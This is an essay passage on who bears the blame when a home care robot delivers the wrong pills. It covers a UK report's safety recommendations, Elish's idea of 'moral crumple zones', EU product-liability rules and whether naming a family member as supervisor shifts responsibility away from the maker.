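The British report *Automating the Home* (2025), from the Institution of Mechanical Engineers, deals mostly with socially assistive robots, which help through reminders and conversation. *Clearer rules needed to keep home care robots safe, ethical and effective*, a Loughborough University press release about the report, says that the UK has no clear framework for such robots in people's homes. Existing standards for industrial and hospital robots don't adequately account for children, pets and untrained users.

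The report makes nine recommendations, including legally enforced safety standards for robots in homes, based on models such as ISO 13482, and national guidelines on consent and on when a robot needs human oversight. It also calls for regular testing in different kinds of home, a national system to track safety problems, and a dedicated regulator. Tracking would probably help most with rare errors, since one family can't tell whether a wrong pill box was a one-off or the tenth case that week. The case for such rules is even stronger for a robot that can knock its user over.

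### The daughter who approved the wrong pills

A daughter approves a robot's pill delivery to her mother from her phone. Her mother takes the wrong tablets and ends up in hospital. The daughter's name is next to the approval in the log, so she is the obvious person to blame.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people who work with an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, even if they had little control over it, and that this protects the technology's reputation. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its speed sensors iced up and the autopilot disconnected. Much of the blame went to the pilots, although automation had left them with little practice in flying by hand and then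 suddenly returned control to them.

Whether the daughter deserves blame depends on what she could have seen and done.

| What happened | Could she have prevented it? | Who should mainly answer |
|---|---|---|
| The picture clearly showed the morning label, and she had time to read it | Yes | The maker for the wrong choice, and the daughter for part of the harm |
| A privacy filter made the label unreadable | Only by refusing | The maker, for asking her to check something she couldn't see |
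| She approved the right box, but the robot delivered another | No | The maker |
| The carer had filled the box with the wrong tablets | No | The carer's employer |

Even if she could have read the label, her mistake was predictable. In the earlier invented figures, the robot chooses the wrong box on 1 percent of evenings and the daughter misses a fifth of those errors, so she has about a 52 percent chance of approving at least one wrong box in a year. Across 1,000 such homes, the maker should expect about 730 wrong approvals a year. It can know in advance that they will happen, though not which daughters will make them. The Machinery Regulation requires makers to design for foreseeable human errors, so a maker that it covers would have trouble presenting each one as a surprise.

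A remote operator can be in the same position when several robots call her at once. If someone is hurt while waiting, the record may include her late answer but not the fact that she was helping another household.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, gives the woman some protection. If a defect in the robot injured her, the maker owes her compensation whether or not it was careless. The daughter's mistake doesn't reduce what her mother can claim from the maker, although national law may let the maker recover part of it from the daughter. The maker also can't avoid liability through app terms that make the family responsible for every approval. But the woman still has to show that the robot was defective, and the maker could argue that the approval step made it reasonably safe.

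The result may therefore depend on records that the maker holds. The safety data required by the Machinery Regulation is meant only for authorities checking compliance. Mahler expects that this data could matter in disputes about accidents, but that other people may struggle to get it. Under the new Directive, a court can order a maker to disclose relevant evidence. It would be simpler for the app to give the daughter a copy of each picture she approved, so that she could show whether the label was legible.

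### When naming a supervisor helps

A good reply to the worry about blame is that naming a supervisor gives people reasons to prevent accidents. If nobody is named, the maker can blame the family, the family can blame the agency, and none of them has much reason to prevent the next accident. A named supervisor has a reason to complain about unreadable pictures before anyone gets hurt, and to refuse tasks she can't supervise properly. If she is an employee, her employer generally has to pay for her negligence at work, so it has a reason to train her and to limit how many robots she looks after.

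This reply works well for a remote operator employed by the maker or a carer employed by a provider, because the employer can change the conditions that lead to mistakes. It works badly for the daughter, who can't redesign the app or improve the robot's ability to read labels. Naming her as supervisor may just shift responsibility for mistakes away from the company that can.

In the earlier figures, €10 of expected harm remains each evening even with the daughter's approval. A locked dispenser would reduce that to €0.50 without anyone's approval, preventing about €3,500 of harm a year in each home. If the maker has to pay for that harm, a dispenser that costs a few hundred euros is worth adding, but the maker has little financial reason to add one if only the daughter is held responsible.

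The daughter can still have a role if the household and the maker define it narrowly. She might agree to read the label in a clear picture between eight and nine in the evening, with a second person as backup when she can't answer. The maker would remain responsible for what happens after she approves, and the carer's agency for the box's contents.
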